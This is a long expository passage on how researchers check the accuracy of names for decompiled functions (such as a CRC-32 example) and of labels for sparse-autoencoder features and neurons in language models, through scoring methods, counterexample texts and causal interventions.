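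Scores vary more when the sample is small. In Neuronpedia's runs, a feature normally has 20 active texts and five inactive ones, so one wrong answer on an inactive text lowers its balanced accuracy by 0.1. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several samples and reporting how much the results differ.

### Good labels for random networks

Even a reliable score could be high for features that have nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

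The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the small ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so a repeated word got different numbers each time. Labels for that version scored close to chance. Fuzzing can therefore detect when a feature has no consistent pattern, but some features in a random network evidently do have one.

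Many of them are single words. A random network gives the same word the same numbers at its input, and its later layers apparently preserve enough of this for an SAE to find a direction for the word. In the random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature's strongest examples were all the word "small", and another's were all "tasks". A label such as "the word 'small'" could be perfectly accurate, but it would describe a property of the text rather than something the network learned in training.

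Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the two cases, the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature active on only one word has an entropy of 0, and the value rises as the activation spreads over more words. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had a clear group of features that were active on many different words and still had high-scoring labels.

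Korznikov and colleagues similarly found high label scores for SAE directions that were barely trained, though Paulo and colleagues measured a median fuzzing score of only 0.55 for an SAE with no training at all. A high average label score is good evidence that the labels fit the features, but a researcher would also need the score for a random copy of the network to argue that the features reflect something the network learned.

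### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) separate these cases by leaving out the label. They show a person or a language model four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, with tokens marked in all five, and ask for the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

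Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well and badly on much the same features, and the rank correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.85. So when accuracy on a feature is high but its label scores badly, the label is probably the problem. The test can't help a researcher choose between two labels, though, and it doesn't show where a pattern ends. Anyone could pick out a text about gardening placed among four that contain "don't stop" without learning whether the feature is also active on "can't stop".

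Tian and colleagues test a feature's sensitivity, the share of newly written texts that activate it, without using the feature's label. In early trials, including the label in the prompt used to write the texts made them less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Sensitivity and label scores correlated at only 0.24 across 2,061 features. Of the 1,347 features with high-scoring labels mentioned earlier, 23 were active on no more than a fifth of their new texts. Their labels would predict activity in many places where the features are inactive, and random inactive texts are unlikely to include those places. Tian and colleagues left out about four fifths of the features they first sampled, mostly because they were too rare or became inactive when the texts were shortened. Features that depend on a long context are therefore probably underrepresented.

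### Agreement with a word and agreement with behaviour

F1 scores a function name by how well it matches the words one programmer chose. Simulation, detection and fuzzing instead score a label by how well it matches what the feature does, whatever its wording. In the earlier examples, "scan dir" for `find_files` and "new" for `get_trash_path` both had an F1 of 0. A test based on behaviour would score "scan dir" higher, because a reader could predict roughly what the function returns from that name but not from "new".

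| | F1 against the original name | Tests of a label's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A good synonym | Loses marks unless a list of synonyms includes it | Should score as well as the original wording |
| A misleading answer | Scores 0, the same as a placeholder | Can score below a useless label, since its predictions are wrong |
| The right words in the wrong order | Full marks | Loses marks if the new order leads to wrong predictions |
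| Behaviour that the test texts don't include | Irrelevant to the score | Goes untested |
| Repeating the test | The same score every time | A different score with other texts or another scorer |

F1 compares each prediction with a fixed answer, the programmer's own name, so its result doesn't depend on how well a scorer understands the prediction. But it also treats the programmer's bad names and spelling mistakes as correct. The label tests avoid these problems, but their results depend on the choice of texts and the scorer's ability.

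Both kinds of score are too high when the test repeats material the model has already been given. Duplicate functions raised the published function-naming scores. Chen found that in delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, 10 of the 50 test texts for each feature were also among the examples given to the explainer.

The label tests also don't measure whether a label describes the feature's purpose. F1 would count `username` as wrong for the field `key`, but both names would pass a test of behaviour. A high score for a feature's label is likewise only weak evidence of what the network uses the feature for.

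## Checking one name or label directly

A good average score doesn't show that any particular name or label is right. To check one, an analyst can predict what should happen if it is correct and test that prediction. A name like `crc32` is unusually easy to check because a published standard specifies the correct output for every input.

### Is this function CRC-32?

CRC-32 is a checksum that ZIP files and PNG images, among others, use to detect damaged data. Suppose that an analyst finds this function in a stripped binary (the program is invented, but the constants are standard):

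```c
unsigned int sub_402A10(unsigned __int8 *a1, int a2)
{
  unsigned int v3;

  v3 = 0xFFFFFFFF;
  while ( a2-- )
    v3 = dword_408000[(unsigned __int8)(v3 ^ *a1++)] ^ (v3 >> 8);
  return ~v3;
}
```

`sub_402A10` starts with every bit of `v3` set, uses each byte of the input to look up a number in a table, and inverts the final result. To find it, the analyst searched for well-known constants and found 0xEDB88320 in a function that fills a 256-entry table, `dword_408000`. The analyst then checked the table's cross-references, the decompiler's record of every place where the program calls a function or uses a piece of data, and saw that `sub_402A10` reads the table. The cross-references of `sub_402A10` list its callers.

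| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 0xEDB88320 | CRC-32C, a common variant that uses 0x82F63B78 | Whether the rest of the calculation is standard |
| All 256 table entries match a standard table | A modified table | The starting value and the final inversion |
| A caller compares the result with a number stored in a file, near the string "archive is damaged" | That this caller uses the result for something other than error checking | Which checksum it is |
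| The input "123456789" returns 0xCBF43926 | JAMCRC, which uses the same table but returns 0x340BC6D9 | Other inputs and other callers |

The test run is the strongest evidence for the name, because an unrelated function that returned an arbitrary 32-bit number would match the expected answer only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

One correct answer doesn't show that the function is correct for every input. Nine characters use at most nine of the 256 table entries, so the run could miss an error in any of the others. The table comparison checks those entries too, and the listing shows that every byte goes through the same line, with no special cases. In a long or deliberately obscured function, the analyst might have to rely on more test runs instead.

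The purpose of the checksum is harder to establish. Some malware finds system functions by the checksums of their names, so that it doesn't have to contain the names as text. A `crc32` function used for this would also return 0xCBF43926. The analyst would have to look at every caller, since one might check archives while another hides function names. Unlike a signature match, the test also can't identify the library the code came from.

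### How analysts test their guesses

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 experienced analysts recreate a recent piece of work and asked them to explain each decision. The analysts generally started with an overview of the program, then scanned the parts that looked promising, and ran small experiments to answer specific questions. The answers usually raised new questions, so the analysts went back to scanning.

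Most of their early guesses came from clues like those in the CRC-32 example. Fifteen of the 16 looked at strings and calls to library functions, and 11 looked at constants. Seven searched the web for constants or strings they thought were unique to one algorithm.

Thirteen analysts ran the program under chosen conditions to check a hypothesis, usually in a debugger. To have outputs to compare with the program's, eight rewrote part of the code as they expected it to work, and five looked for a public version of the algorithm. One analyst who suspected that some malware used Blowfish encryption downloaded an open-source version and compared its structure with the malware's code. He then ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's author had modified the algorithm.

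Analysts don't test every guess this carefully. One was reading a short function in a card game when he noticed values counting from 0 to 51 and a variable called `hold`, a poker term. He concluded that the function handled a deck of cards and moved on. Nine analysts read some code line by line, mostly when it was simple or the program was hard to run. Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way.

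These counts include only what people mentioned or showed. The analysts had also already finished the work, so they may have forgotten some wrong guesses. *RE-mind* (2022) avoids the memory problem by recording 72 people, 33 of them experts, as they worked on two unfamiliar binaries. But participants had to read assembly code without running it, so the study can't show how people use test runs.

Analysts may also lose track of what they have tested. The engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had difficulty managing their hypotheses and organising their results. A decompiler displays the name `crc32` the same way whether someone ran the function or guessed from a constant, so a colleague who opens the file later can't tell which.

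### Texts written to break a label

A researcher can check a feature label by running the network on text that could show the label is wrong. For the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", one such text is "I can't stop laughing".

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran such tests on GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases, and the researchers put each one into a sentence. They also collected sentences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fitted the label.

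Only 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated a neuron fitted its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003".

The original scores had missed these errors because they came from top-and-random sets with only five random texts each. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the chance of that is

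1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With one text in a thousand, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time.

A label also has to be clear before anyone can find a counterexample to it. In "Don't miss your stop", "stop" comes after "don't" but not directly after it, so the researcher has to decide what the label means before looking at the activation. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the even vaguer phrase "related to".

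Newer labels have similar faults. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a manual check of labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2. In that check, 38% of the labels failed in identifiable ways. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were factually wrong, and some described the input when the feature was about predicting the output.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address overly broad labels by testing them on sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They also divide each label into components, so that it can describe a polysemantic feature, and revise it over several rounds by searching a tree of possible versions. They report that both changes improve the labels, and that these non-activating sentences expose biases in existing methods.

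In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove a more ambitious label, "reasoning". Earlier studies had applied this label to features that were more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But such solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", and a feature might respond only to those words.

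For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, though some of these increases were small. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase.

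Gemini 3 Pro then looked for counterexamples to the label for 248 features that had passed this test. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning to deactivate the feature without changing the meaning. One text that activated a supposed reasoning feature began, "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". The label failed for all 248 features.

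This is strong evidence that none of these features tracks reasoning in general. It's weaker evidence that they have nothing to do with reasoning, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and few short labels would pass that test. Ma and colleagues also leave open whether reasoning is spread over many features, in which case no single feature could pass.

### Suppressing, amplifying and swapping

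New texts can test only when a feature is active. To test what the network does with it, a researcher changes its value:

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

Here x is the list of activations for one token, d is the feature's direction, f is the feature's current value and f′ is its new value. Setting f′ to 0 suppresses the feature, and setting it above f amplifies it, as TokenChange does. In a swap, f′ is the feature's value from a run on a different text. The rest of x stays the same, including anything the SAE doesn't reproduce.

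The label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" describes only what activates the feature, so a researcher can't predict from the label alone what suppressing the feature will do. The researcher has to add an assumption about how the network uses the feature, for example that suppressing it will make "until" a less likely next word. If nothing happens, the label could still be right and the assumption wrong.

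Swapping a neuron's value between prompts can test more exact predictions. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should continue with 2024. If the neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for a prompt containing 2000 should change the answer to 2001.

The researchers ran swaps like this for four groups of labels (numbers, verbs, times and places) on tasks such as converting miles and naming capitals. In each layer, they swapped the neurons whose labels had the best scores, from the top 1% up to the whole layer. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones. Swapping neurons labelled as responding to numbers changed it more often than that, but much less often than swapping neurons that the researchers picked by how closely their activations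 followed the concept in the test texts.

No single neuron changed the model's answer in the way its label predicted. Swapping whole layers did change the answers, so the reason is probably that the network spreads these concepts over many neurons, not that the labels were wrong. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons, picked by their activations, accounted for 80% of the effect. The error rates of these early labels are now mainly of historical interest, but swapping is still one of the most exact tests available.

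SAE features can also match a concept without having much effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. Removing the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features closest to that direction had about a third as much effect as removing the direction itself, and removing 16 features chosen partly by how active they were had about two thirds as much.

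### When an effect doesn't confirm the label

If an intervention does change the output, the change may not come from the feature's normal role. Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" and "hair" features by different amounts while Gemma 2 continued the words "She saw a":

| Amount | "primary" feature | "hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A woman dressed in black | A woman dressed in black |
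| Medium | A teacher | A girl whose hair was a mess |
| High | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

Arad and colleagues count the teacher as no effect, and the repeated "school" only continues the word "primary". Neither confirms the label "education" for the first feature, though someone who had chosen that label might think both did. Large doses are especially hard to interpret because later layers receive activations unlike those they normally process. To measure output scores, Arad and colleagues added ten times the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt, far more than most features ever reach.

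A large dose can also activate other features. The SAE calculates every feature from the same list of numbers, so adding to one direction changes the input to all features whose encoder directions overlap with it. Suppose all directions have length 1 and another feature's encoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with d. Adding 50 along d raises that feature's input by 10, which could easily be enough to switch it on. The researcher might then attribute the second feature's effect to the first.

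Suppressing a feature can instead make a correct label look wrong. If another feature carries the same information, or later layers compensate for the loss, the output may hardly change.

Researchers usually answer these objections by running matched controls. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which each prompt assigns answers to pairs of words. For example, the answer might be "find" whenever "produce" and "smell" both appear in a list. They found nine features active on nearly all of these prompts, and suppressing them together lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Suppressing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly lowered it only to 93.6%, on average over 20 such sets.

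Damage from suppressing any nine active features can't explain a difference that large. The pattern was the same in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, although the drop from suppressing the chosen features ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. These results are for whole sets of features, so they don't show that each feature in a set matters.

When amplifying a feature, a researcher can also plot a dose curve, which shows how the effect changes as the feature's value increases. An effect that begins within the feature's normal range and grows steadily is good evidence that the feature contributes to it in ordinary use. An effect that appears only at ten times the normal maximum reveals little about ordinary use. Plotting the results for a control direction of the same length on the same chart shows how much of the effect any change of that size would produce.

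When researchers test a whole dictionary, some features will pass by chance. With 16,000 features that do nothing and a 5% significance threshold, about 800 would seem to have an effect. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a procedure that limits the share of such false discoveries, even if the researcher stops collecting data as soon as the result looks clear.

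A real effect can also vary between texts. Hoang and colleagues suppressed single features in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's logits. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between these changes, which is close to 1 if the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. Few features did. A label can still be correct when the effect varies. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should have a different effect for each word, so a test on a single prompt could easily produce a wrong label, such as "promotes the word 'find'".

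### Rival labels that predict the same effect

Controls and dose curves can show that a feature causes an effect, but two different labels may both predict that effect. Ma, Liang and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change how it answers, even if the feature plays no role in reconsidering an answer. A better test score after amplification would therefore not confirm the label "reasoning". In their small trial, amplifying three candidate features left accuracy unchanged in one case and lowered it in the other two, on one test from 37.9% to 13.6%.

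Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, designed an experiment to distinguish between two possible labels for a direction. They studied directions calculated from pairs of examples, not SAE features, but the problem is the same. Models had to judge whether behaviour in a given setting was taboo, normal or expected, and answer A, B or C. In the examples used to calculate one direction, C stood for "expected". Adding this direction made the models favour C, which would happen whether the direction represented "expected" or the letter C.

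The researchers then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected", a direction for the meaning should favour A, and a direction for the letter should still favour C. These are the average effects over several such directions, measured as changes in log-probability:

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
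| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |

In all five reassignments, the effect followed the letter more than the meaning. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the average effect of random directions of the same length, but this matched control had not exposed the problem. The effects at three doses correlated well (0.83 to 0.96) with predictions from the network's response to very small changes, so the model was not simply breaking down under a large push.

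The result was different on another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, where the effect followed the meaning in all five reassignments. The intended label can therefore be right, but the original test couldn't show this because the letter and the meaning always agreed.

### How much each name or label predicts

A test is most useful when the closest rival predicts a different result:

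| Name or label | Test result that fits it | Rival | Does this result rule out the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `crc32` | "123456789" returns 0xCBF43926 | JAMCRC | Yes |
| `is_private`, the parameter that DIRE called `create` | When it is 0, opening a missing file for writing still creates the file | `create` | Yes |
| "years" | Swapping in the value from "2000" changes the answer to 2001 | "numbers" | No |
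| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | The feature is active on "don't stop the music" | "the word 'stop'" | No, but inactivity on "bus stop" would |
| "expected" | Adding the direction favours C | "the letter C" | No, but reassigning the letters could |

The main problem with checking a feature label is that a slightly too broad label would usually make the same correct prediction as an accurate one. Luck is a smaller problem, because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so correctly predicting activity on a particular token is unlikely to happen by chance. Any input would distinguish JAMCRC from CRC-32, since JAMCRC always returns the inverse of CRC-32, but to distinguish "the word 'stop'" from the narrower label, the researcher has to think of the right text.

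Many function names are less precise than `crc32`. Almost no test could contradict the name `process_data`, while the feature label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is much easier to prove wrong. The label "reasoning" was hard to test, like `process_data`, until Ma, Liang and colleagues specified that the feature should be active on reasoning in any wording and inactive on text that only sounds like reasoning.
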